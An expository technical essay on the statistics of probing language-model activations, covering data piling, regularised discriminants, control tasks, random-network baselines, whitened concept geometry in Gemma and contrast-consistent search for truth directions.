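In high dimensions this share falls abruptly from almost 1 to almost 0 around n = 2(d + 1). With d = 4,096, the width of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a probe can separate more than 98% of labellings of 8,000 points but only about 1% of labellings of 8,400. For BERT, the fall comes around n = 1,538. The sentiment probes above used tenfold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences, which leaves 900 for training. With that few examples, the probes could have fitted almost any labels perfectly.

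A perfect fit also leaves the class of most new points undecided. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training set can assign it to different classes. With random labels and a large d, nearly every new point is ambiguous until n reaches about 2d, and a third are still ambiguous at n = 4d. Ambiguity is less of a problem with labels for a real concept because examples of the same class tend to lie together, a case that Cover set aside.

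When n is at most d + 1, the probe can do more than separate the classes. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied directions along which every training example of one class has the same score and every example of the other class has another. Usually there are infinitely many, and the maximal data piling direction is the one with the largest distance between the two scores. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, give its formula:

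w = Σ̂⁻Δμ̂,

where the hats mark estimates from the sample and Σ̂⁻ is the pseudo-inverse of the total covariance, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. With more examples than dimensions, the same formula gives Fisher's discriminant. With fewer, the within-class variance along w is zero, and Fisher's ratio of between-class to within-class variance is infinite. A histogram of the training scores shows two spikes. It looks like perfect evidence for a concept, but random labels produce it too.

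Data piling also affects probes that are not derived from Fisher's formula, such as the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is a linear classifier fitted to make the gap between two classes as wide as possible, with an adjustable penalty for points on the wrong side. Carmichael and Marron proved that when the penalty is small enough and the classes are of equal size, the SVM's direction is exactly the mean difference. When the penalty is large and d is at least n − 1, it is the maximal data piling direction computed from a subset of the examples. Choosing the penalty therefore resembles choosing λ in the regularised discriminants that Sadeghi and Becker compared.

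A probe that piles up its training examples, and so scores perfectly on them, may be useless or excellent on new data. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) builds on a 2021 result about samples of fixed size in a growing number of dimensions. Under certain conditions on the covariance, some directions pile up new examples as well, and classification becomes perfect in the limit. In some of these cases the best λ is negative.

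### Why ignoring correlations can help

Fisher's discriminant corrects for correlated noise, but with few examples the correction is mostly estimation error. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares it, for normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix, with a rule that sets all estimated correlations to zero and divides each column's mean difference by that column's variance. If the ratio of dimensions to examples, d/n, grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule (with the pseudo-inverse) rises to 50%, the same as guessing.

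The proof uses the easiest covariance, the identity. After the two class means are subtracted, the sample covariance of 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions has only 198 nonzero eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenvectors point in random directions. Fisher's rule can use only the part of the mean difference that lies in the span of those eigenvectors, which is on average 198/4,096 of its squared length, or about 22% of its length. If the true means lie 2 standard deviations apart, the rule separates new examples by at most about 0.44 standard deviations, even when it uses the exact mean difference.

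The rule that ignores correlations has no such problem, because it estimates only d variances. Suppose the means lie c standard deviations apart in the direction that separates them best, so that the lowest possible error is Φ(−c/2). As long as log d is small compared with n, the worst-case error of the simple rule approaches

Φ(−c√K/(1 + K)),

where K is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the true correlation matrix. With no correlations, K is 1 and the rule is optimal. For c = 4, the error is 2.3% at K = 1, at most 7% at K = 5 and at most 24% at K = 30, which is roughly the ratio that Bickel and Levina read off a set of gene measurements from leukaemia patients. On those data the simple rule did much better than Fisher's.

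The simple rule fails if K is huge. When every pair of columns has correlation 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.1(d − 1) and the others are 0.9, so K is about 456 at d = 4,096 and the worst-case error is close to 50% again. A direction that moves many activation columns together would also make K large. The rule also depends on the choice of columns, which is awkward for the residual stream because its coordinate axes have no special role. Bickel and Levina's compromise keeps correlations only between neighbouring columns. This suits time series, but neighbouring activation columns have no particular connection.

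These results also assume that one can estimate the class means well. Bickel and Levina ensure this by requiring the means to be small in all but the early coordinates. Fan and Fan (2007) showed that without such knowledge, errors in the estimated means add up over the coordinates, and the rule that ignores correlations can also be as bad as guessing.

### Noise in the mean difference

If we draw 100 examples from each of two identical populations with d = 4,096 and variance 1 in every direction, the noise in the mean difference has an expected squared length of 4dτ/n = 4 × 4,096 × 1/200 = 81.9. The sample means therefore lie about 9 standard deviations apart. If the data are normally distributed, the training examples within each sample also have a standard deviation of about 1 along the line between the means. A probe that uses the mean difference then has an AUROC of practically 1 on the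 200 training examples, but 0.5 on new examples.

Now suppose the true means lie 2 apart. The noise is nearly at a right angle to the true difference, so the estimate's cosine with the true direction is about

2/√(4 + 81.9) = 0.22.

On new data, the estimated direction separates the classes by 2 × 0.22 = 0.43 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. The true direction would give 0.92. With 10,000 examples per class, the noise has a squared length of only 0.82, so the cosine rises to 0.91 and the AUROC to 0.90.

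Detecting that two classes differ takes far less data than estimating the direction in which they differ. If the populations are identical and each class has 100 examples, the squared length of the difference between the sample means averages 81.9, with a standard deviation of only 1.8. A true difference of length 2 adds 4 to that average, which is more than two standard deviations. A test could therefore give fairly strong evidence that the classes differ, even though the estimated direction is still about 78 degrees from the true one.

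When variances are unequal, the noise in the mean difference is largest in the directions where activations vary most. Suppose 96 of the 4,096 directions have variance 32 and the other 4,000 have variance 0.256. The average variance is still 1, so the noise still has an expected length of 9, but three quarters of its squared length lies in the 96 high-variance directions. The next table shows results for true differences in various directions. In every row, the classes lie 2 standard deviations apart along the true direction, there are 100 examples per class, and the covariance is known exactly. The last three columns give the AUROC of (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ̂ on new data.

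| Variances | Cosine of mean difference with true one | Mean difference (λ = ∞) | λ = 1 | Fisher (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Unequal, concept in a direction with variance 32 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Unequal, concept in a direction with variance 0.256 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A difference of two standard deviations along a high-variance direction has length 11.3, which stands out from the noise. Along a low-variance direction it has length 1, and the mean difference misses it almost completely. Fisher's rescaling treats all directions alike, which helps in the last row and hurts in the middle one. Setting λ to the average variance does nearly as well as the better method in both rows. Sadeghi and Becker's probes worked best near this value, perhaps partly because of noise in the estimated means as well as errors in the estimated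 covariance.

Unequal variances also make directions more similar by chance. Mean differences from two independent samples of identical populations have a typical cosine of ±0.016 when all variances are equal, but ±0.08 in the unequal example. A cosine of 0.1 between two concept directions, which would be surprising if the variances were equal, could therefore easily arise by chance in the unequal example.

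### Checks against fitting noise

Shrinkage, set by λ in the regularised discriminant, stops the formula from dividing by variances that are close to zero only because the sample is small. It does not correct the error in the estimated mean difference. In the example above, no λ gives a cosine higher than 0.22 when all variances are equal. Improving on that requires more examples or prior knowledge of where the difference lies.

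Researchers can detect that a probe has fitted noise by testing it on held-out data, provided that nobody used those data to make choices. With 300 test sentences and no signal, accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points around 50%. If a researcher tries 12 independent probes and reports the best, the expected accuracy is about 55%. The effect is smaller in practice because real layers resemble one another, but researchers should still choose the layer and λ on one part of the data and measure the final accuracy on another.

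A permutation test shows how well a whole procedure scores when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats every step, including the choice of layer, and records the score. If k of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so 20 shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores that high. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. It takes the method from statistics and cites work on randomisation tests and corrections for multiple tests, but it doesn't cite Cover, Bickel and Levina, or the work on data piling.

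Another control keeps the labels and randomises the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies both controls to mean-difference probes computed on one dataset and tested on another. The controls' scores differed more in spread than in average, so the study measures each result in units of the relevant control's spread. The spreads may differ because, by the noise calculation, mean differences from shuffled labels lean towards high-variance directions, while directions drawn uniformly at random do not.

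### Control tasks

Testing on held-out data and shuffling labels can both fail to detect memorisation when the same items recur in training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained on almost 40,000 grammatically labelled sentences from the Penn Treebank, so examples far outnumbered dimensions. A probe could still succeed on held-out sentences by recognising each word and memorising its usual part of speech, because those sentences contain mostly the same words as the training data.

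Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be an adverb. The word's grammar doesn't predict this label, so the probe has to memorise it. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, with accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

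| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer may have led in accuracy only because it makes words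 easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises control tasks as unlike real language. A control task gives each word the same label everywhere, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for a control task is to memorise the label of every known word and guess the most common label for the rest.

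*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more serious problem with selectivity. Its method prompts the language model itself for labels instead of fitting a separate classifier. This probe had the worst selectivity of those tested, with 74% accuracy on the control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. Yet other experiments in the study indicated that it depended least on its own capacity. The study attributes the contradiction to the mistaken assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Activations contain each word's identity, which fully determines its random label. A low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe memorises well, that the activations make words easy to recognise, or both.

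The recent review by Barez and colleagues still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but it describes them as random labels assigned to inputs and omits the rule that a word keeps the same label wherever it appears. Without that rule, a control task is a test with shuffled labels and no longer detects whether a probe has memorised words.

### Networks with random weights

A random network preserves much of its input, so it gives a baseline for what a probe can read without any learned computation. Hewitt and Liang mention such baselines as common practice by 2019 and recommend control tasks alongside them. What the baseline measures depends on which weights are random. If all of them are, the probe can read only the information carried by the words themselves. In the test on place coordinates, the token vectors stayed as trained, so the test measured only what the later layers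 add. Those vectors explain 45% of the variance, but training produced them, so this figure is not evidence against learning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further baselines, including shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotations are a poor check on most linear probes, because the mean difference and the regularised discriminants rotate with the data and give every example the same score as before. Rotation does mix the columns of the activations, so it can test claims about single columns.

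Sparse autoencoders need a random baseline as well, because people judge them largely by whether their features look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three versions of the same models with random weights. The first version replaced all the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained token vectors. The third used the models as they were before training.

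Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model read texts on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. Given other texts with some tokens marked, the model then used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The AUROC of these judgements is the feature's interpretability score. For the larger models, scores were similar for trained and random networks. Scores were near chance in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations also differed much less between trained and random networks than between either of these and the control.

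Their explanation is partly a matter of linear algebra. Suppose the token vectors are already sparse combinations of a few directions, h = Dz + noise, where z has few large entries. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z + W × noise,

which has the same sparse weights z and a new dictionary WD. A random layer thus passes on whatever sparse structure the words bring with them. In small artificial examples, random nonlinear layers also seemed to make data sparser than they had been. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the transformers.

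Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the features themselves when they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The interpretability score doesn't account for how hard a feature is to find, and a feature for the word "bridge" can have as good an explanation as a feature for the idea of a bridge, which is harder to find.

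Random networks don't always match trained ones. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. On chess games, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be as rare as most words, so chess input may have less sparse structure for a random network to preserve. They conclude that a high average score is evidence of learned computation only if a random network fails to reach it, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained language models.

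## Whitened concept vectors and the geometry of random word lists

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that language models represent concept hierarchies through right angles, so that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". They also argue that mutually exclusive categories such as mammal, bird and fish lie at the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four). Critics then drew very similar pictures from lists of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly".

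### The causal inner product

The claim concerns the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation vector h into probabilities for the next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ_y, also with d entries, and

P(y) ∝ exp(hᵀγ_y).

These probabilities don't determine any angles. If we replace every γ_y by Aγ_y and every h by (Aᵀ)⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix A, all the dot products hᵀγ_y stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the angle between two unembedding vectors can change a lot.

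Park and colleagues therefore need a choice of coordinates, which they take from an earlier paper by three of them. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary each freely whatever the value of the other, as with the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. A causal inner product is any way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate one, they whiten the unembedding vectors:

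g_y = Σ_γ^(−1/2)(γ_y − γ̄),

where γ̄ and Σ_γ are the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the original coordinates, the inner product of two unembedding differences u and v is uᵀΣ_γ⁻¹v. Whitening also links reading to steering. A difference u between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", corresponds to the steering direction Σ_γ⁻¹u, which has the form of Fisher's discriminant with the vocabulary's covariance in place of Σ_W.

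### From word lists to concept vectors

A steering vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat", or between two words that have nothing to do with animals. In whitened coordinates, adding a vector ℓ to the final activation changes the log-odds between words y and y′ by ℓᵀ(g_y − g_y′). All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with ℓ, and all other words must share a different one. Park and colleagues move the origin so that the other words' dot product is zero, and scale ℓ so that an animal word's dot product with ℓ equals the squared length of ℓ.

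The right angles follow from the same requirement. The vector ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal shifts probability from other animals to mammals. The animal vector should leave that balance alone, so

ℓ_animalᵀ(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

It should also be perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. The simplex follows from assuming that the model can assign any probabilities to a set of mutually exclusive categories. If the vectors for three categories lay on one line, moving along that line could not make the third more likely without changing the ratio between the first two.

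Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. For each category, they multiplied the mean of its whitened word vectors by the inverse of those vectors' covariance. This is Fisher's formula with the rest of the vocabulary treated as a single point at the origin. Because the lists are much shorter than 2,048 words, Park and colleagues estimated the covariance with Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's shrinkage method. They call the procedure linear discriminant analysis and cite Ledoit and Wolf, but not Fisher.

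The cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors were close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. Results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. When Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero.

Park and colleagues also report a steering test. Adding the normalised vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. But the change is ℓᵀ(g_y − g_y′) in every context, so you can compute it without running the model on any text, and they used the same words to estimate the vectors. The test therefore mostly measures how well the vectors fit their own word lists. The change for reptiles over mammals also has a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so the odds between a particular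 reptile and a particular mammal often change by a factor of three, although the theory predicts no change for any pair.

### The same pictures from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) ran Park and colleagues' code on other words. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. Another had five "categories" of about 100 unrelated words each. In the plots, joy words scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect them to have negative scores because joy and sadness are opposites. The nonsense categories gave the same perpendicular pattern as the animals and also formed a simplex. The animal categories did too when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with an untrained, random one. In their abstract for the blog track of ICLR 2025, a machine learning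 conference, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

For a small vocabulary, this is exactly right. Take n linearly independent vectors in d dimensions, with n no larger than d, and write them as the rows of a matrix G. The singular value decomposition gives G = USVᵀ, where U is an n × n orthogonal matrix, S is diagonal with positive entries, and the n columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors. Without centring, the matrix to whiten by is GᵀG/n = VS²Vᵀ/n. Its inverse square root, restricted to the span of the vectors, is √n VS⁻¹Vᵀ. The whitened vectors are the rows of

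USVᵀ × √n VS⁻¹Vᵀ = √n UVᵀ,

and their dot products with one another are the entries of nUVᵀVUᵀ = nI. Every pair is perpendicular, whatever the original vectors were. If we subtract the mean first, as Park and colleagues do, each pair instead has a cosine of −1/(n − 1), and the n vectors are the corners of a regular simplex.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". Without centring, whitening turns the tokens into six perpendicular vectors, which we can scale to length 1 and use as coordinate axes. The concept vectors are then

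ℓ_blegg = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/3, ℓ_rube = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)/3,

ℓ_lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), ℓ_nant = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The blegg vector has a dot product of 1/3 with each blegg and 0 with each rube, as the theory requires. The difference ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg is (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/3, and its dot product with ℓ_blegg is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The difference ℓ_nant − ℓ_lant is perpendicular to both ℓ_blegg and ℓ_rube − ℓ_blegg. So all the predicted right angles hold, even though the hierarchy is made up. With centring, each pair of tokens has a cosine of −0.2, but the category means still satisfy all three equations.

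### A vocabulary larger than the width

Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening can't make all of them perpendicular. It does make them as nearly perpendicular as possible on average. After whitening, GᵀG = nI, so the squared dot products over all n² pairs of tokens add up to n²d. Suppose every whitened vector has the same squared length, which must then be d. The n pairings of a token with itself contribute nd² to the sum, and the other pairs have a root-mean-square cosine of

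√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For Gemma this is 0.022, the same as for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. No set of vectors of equal length has a lower value. This result holds for any full-rank unembedding matrix, trained or not.

But this is an average over about 33 billion pairs, and a few thousand animal words could be far from perpendicular to one another without affecting it. The argument for six tokens therefore doesn't apply to Gemma's concept vectors, and we have to look at how the estimates were made.

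The plots of nonsense categories have a simpler explanation. In whitened coordinates, the mean of m unrelated words has length about √(d/m), and each of the m words scores about √(d/m) along it because the word is part of the mean. For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, this score is about 4.5, while words outside the list score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The same effect put the sample means of two identical populations 9 standard deviations apart. Several such means are also nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length, so they form an almost regular simplex.

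A reader of Golechha and colleagues' post objected to both the animal plots and the nonsense-list plots. The words on the mammal list are also on the animal list, and both axes come from those lists, so mammals were bound to score high on both axes. The same is true of a nonsense list and the union of all the nonsense lists. The reader asked, "Why would we ever expect this figure to look different". The reader also noticed that Park and colleagues' code appears to use only the part of the mammal vector perpendicular to the animal vector as the vertical axis, so the plotted axes are perpendicular by construction.

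Real categories do differ from random ones in size. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the criticism, reported rerunning the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens also formed simplices, but closer to the centre than the animals did. This would be expected if real categories have a shared component as well as noise.

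### Shuffled words and split lists

Park replied to the earlier post, agreeing that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and pointing to a second version that had them. The published paper includes these baselines, which answer part of the criticism.

One control pairs each child category's vector c with the vector p of a random parent. The cosine between c − p and p is then far from zero. This is expected for unrelated vectors because they are perpendicular. If c and p are also equally long, (c − p)ᵀp = −‖p‖², and the cosine is −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the component of c along p equals p. The control is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Park and colleagues' conclusion that the right angles are not a by-product of high dimensions.

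A better control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which turns every category into a random word list but keeps mammals a subset of animals. The right angles remained after this shuffle. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix, using means in place of their estimator. Each of the m words on the parent list has a dot product of about d/m with the list's mean, nearly all of it from the word's own contribution to that mean. Any subset therefore has the same average dot product with the mean as the whole list, which is all a right angle requires.

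They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer all on the parent's list. With shuffled vectors the cosine moved to about −0.2, but with the real ones it stayed near zero. The same calculation predicts the shuffled value. If the parent list is r times as long as the child's, and 70% of the child's words are also on the parent's list, the cosine is

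−0.3/√(r − 0.4),

or −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. The shuffled lists fail because the 30% of words missing from the parent's list score zero on the parent's vector. Real mammals score high on the animal vector even when they played no part in estimating it.

So training gave the unembedding vectors of real categories some structure that nonsense lists lack, and held-out words show this more directly. When Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words, the other 30% had projections near 1, the value the theory predicts, and random words had projections near 0. After shuffling, the held-out words' projections were also near 0. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had similar vectors in the real data but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. This is good evidence that one can read WordNet categories from a direction and that related categories share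 a component. The right angles add little evidence, because they are mostly another way of saying that mammals score about as high on the animal vector as other animals do.

The objection about joy and sadness is weaker. Golechha and colleagues had not estimated a vector for joy in the plot. When Park estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, ten times the typical value for random directions. A positive cosine makes sense if both vectors contain a component for emotion. It also doesn't prevent steering from sadness to joy, as the critics feared it would, because that steering uses the difference between the two vectors.

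Hierarchical structure may also come from how often words appear near one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from these co-occurrences and predicts that, for symmetrical parts of WordNet, the first principal components of word vectors separate broad categories and later ones separate finer ones. The study found this pattern in word2vec, an older set of word vectors, and in large language models. It concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

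*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes a near-zero causal inner product between two concepts as a sign that they are approximately separable. But unrelated directions have near-zero products by default, so such a value is weak evidence unless it is clearly lower than the value from a control with shuffled words.

### Group differences from noise in biology

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2019 over a method called between-group PCA. They describe a skull or a face by the coordinates of many landmark points, compute the mean shape of each group, run PCA on those means alone, and plot every specimen along the resulting axes. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf criticized the method in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, and Bookstein published another critique of its "pathologies". The false groups arise when there are many more measurements than specimens. Neither Park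 and colleagues nor Golechha and colleagues mention this work.

Farnell (2022), in *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis*, repeated the critics' simulations with 300 independent noise variables and three groups that did not differ. The second column of the table gives his average results. The third is calculated from the formula for noise in group means, √(2 × 300/m), where m is the number of specimens in each group.

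| Specimens per group | Variance attributed to group differences | Distance between two group means, in within-group standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5% | 7.7 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.4 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1.4 |

The true value is zero in every cell. A small share of the total variance can look like a large separation because a two-axis plot combines noise from all 300 variables. The three group means are also about equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle, which is the three-group case of the simplex formed by the nonsense categories.

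Farnell's rule of thumb is that every group should have at least as many specimens as there are variables. That seems too lenient for judging separation by eye. With 300 specimens per group, the means of two groups that don't differ are still 1.4 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Even this rule would require about 2,048 words per category for Gemma, whereas Park and colleagues accepted 50 and the nonsense lists had about 100.

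Unequal group sizes can also create false separation. When Farnell kept one group at 10 specimens and raised the others to 300, the small group still stood apart from the rest. Weighting the groups by size corrected the variance estimates but did not remove the false separation. Short word lists should stand out in the same way, because the noise for a list of m words has length √(d/m), which grows as m shrinks.

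The method also overstates real differences when samples are small. In simulations based on 63 coordinates of male and female faces, differences between the sexes accounted for 19.2% of the variance with 10 faces per group and 10.6% with 300, compared with 10.4% in the original data. Farnell cites two later proposals to address this, one using cross-validation and the other combining it with permutation tests. Park and colleagues use held-out words and shuffled vectors for the same purposes.

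### Whitening and transfer between languages

If whitening reveals how a model organises concepts, it might also help with tasks other than making concept vectors orthogonal. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports one result that fits the theory. In 13 of 17 models, mean activation differences between paired words leaned further towards the low-variance directions of the unembedding vectors than random directions did. The unembedding differences themselves, checked in four models, leaned towards high-variance directions. The formula Σ_γ⁻¹u predicts a shift of this kind, because multiplying by Σ_γ⁻¹ shrinks the components along high-variance directions.

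Acharya and colleagues mainly tested whether whitening helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. The plain method finds the rotation that best matches the two languages' vectors. The whitened method whitens the source vectors with the source language's unembedding covariance, rotates them, and then undoes the whitening with the target language's covariance. As a control, they kept each covariance matrix's eigenvalues but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. If the real eigenvectors carry information about concepts, real whitening should do better than this control.

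Real and random whitening were both tested on 17 models and four language pairs, with 0.1 added to every eigenvalue for stability. This addition would weaken both kinds of whitening wherever the eigenvalues are much smaller than 0.1. Real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and random whitening did so in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

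## Principal components of contrast pairs and the search for a truth direction

Fisher's discriminant and the mean difference both need labelled examples. People can only label statements they know to be true or false, but a truth direction would be most useful for checking a model's statements when people don't know the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore looked for such a direction using unlabelled questions.

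### Contrast-consistent search

The method takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one text in this contrast pair is true, and the method does not require knowing which. The most obvious difference between the two texts' activation vectors comes from the last word. Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.

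A probe then turns each normalised vector into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for the probe that minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returns 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term favours confident answers by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. A probe that swaps true and false does equally well on both terms, so the search finds a line but can't identify which end is true. Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test labels.

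Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Prefixes with correct answers had similar effects, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual, which weakens the evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't express.

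A simpler method reached 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point less than the method with the consistency loss. For each question, it subtracts the normalised "No" vector from the normalised "Yes" vector. It then computes the first principal component of these differences and classifies each question by the sign of its score. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a "salient" feature, which often lies along a direction of high variance in the differences.

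### What centring removes

Whether PCA can find truth in the differences depends on what stays the same from pair to pair. Suppose the difference for question i is

Dᵢ = y + sᵢt + noise,

where y is the effect of writing "Yes" instead of "No", t is the vector from false to true, and sᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. If each answer is correct half the time, the average difference is y. Subtracting it leaves ±t plus noise, and truth contributes a variance of ‖t‖² along its own direction. If "Yes" is correct for a share π of the questions, this variance is 4π(1 − π)‖t‖², which at π = 0.9 is only 36% as large. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which took labels.

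In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used PCA to find directions for many concepts, including honesty, happiness and risk. For truthfulness, they put each answer into a prompt about how truthful it is and recorded the activation vector at the last token. They grouped these vectors into pairs, often at random, and scaled the difference within each pair to length 1. They call the first principal component of these differences the reading vector. They used between 5 and 128 pairs, plus a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, picking the answer with the highest score along this vector gave LLaMA-2 chat models an average accuracy of about 60%, compared with 32% for picking the answer with the highest probability under the model.

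Pairing texts at random adds little, because the difference between two independent activation vectors has covariance 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Apart from the effect of rescaling the differences to length 1, their principal components are therefore the same as those of the activations. Pairing helps when the two texts share something that the subtraction should remove, such as their topic. To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues therefore gave the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

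In such labelled pairs, every difference contains +t, so t is part of the average and centring removes it. If m is the average difference and C the covariance of the differences, then

average of DᵢDᵢᵀ = C + mmᵀ.

Ordinary PCA uses C, the covariance matrix of the differences Dᵢ, and uncentred PCA uses C + mmᵀ, where m is the mean difference. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) discusses the case in which m lies along the top eigenvector of the uncentred matrix. Centring can then remove that direction, making the second eigenvector the first. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. This leaves the products DᵢDᵢᵀ unchanged but makes the average difference roughly zero, so ordinary PCA gives roughly the same result as uncentred PCA.

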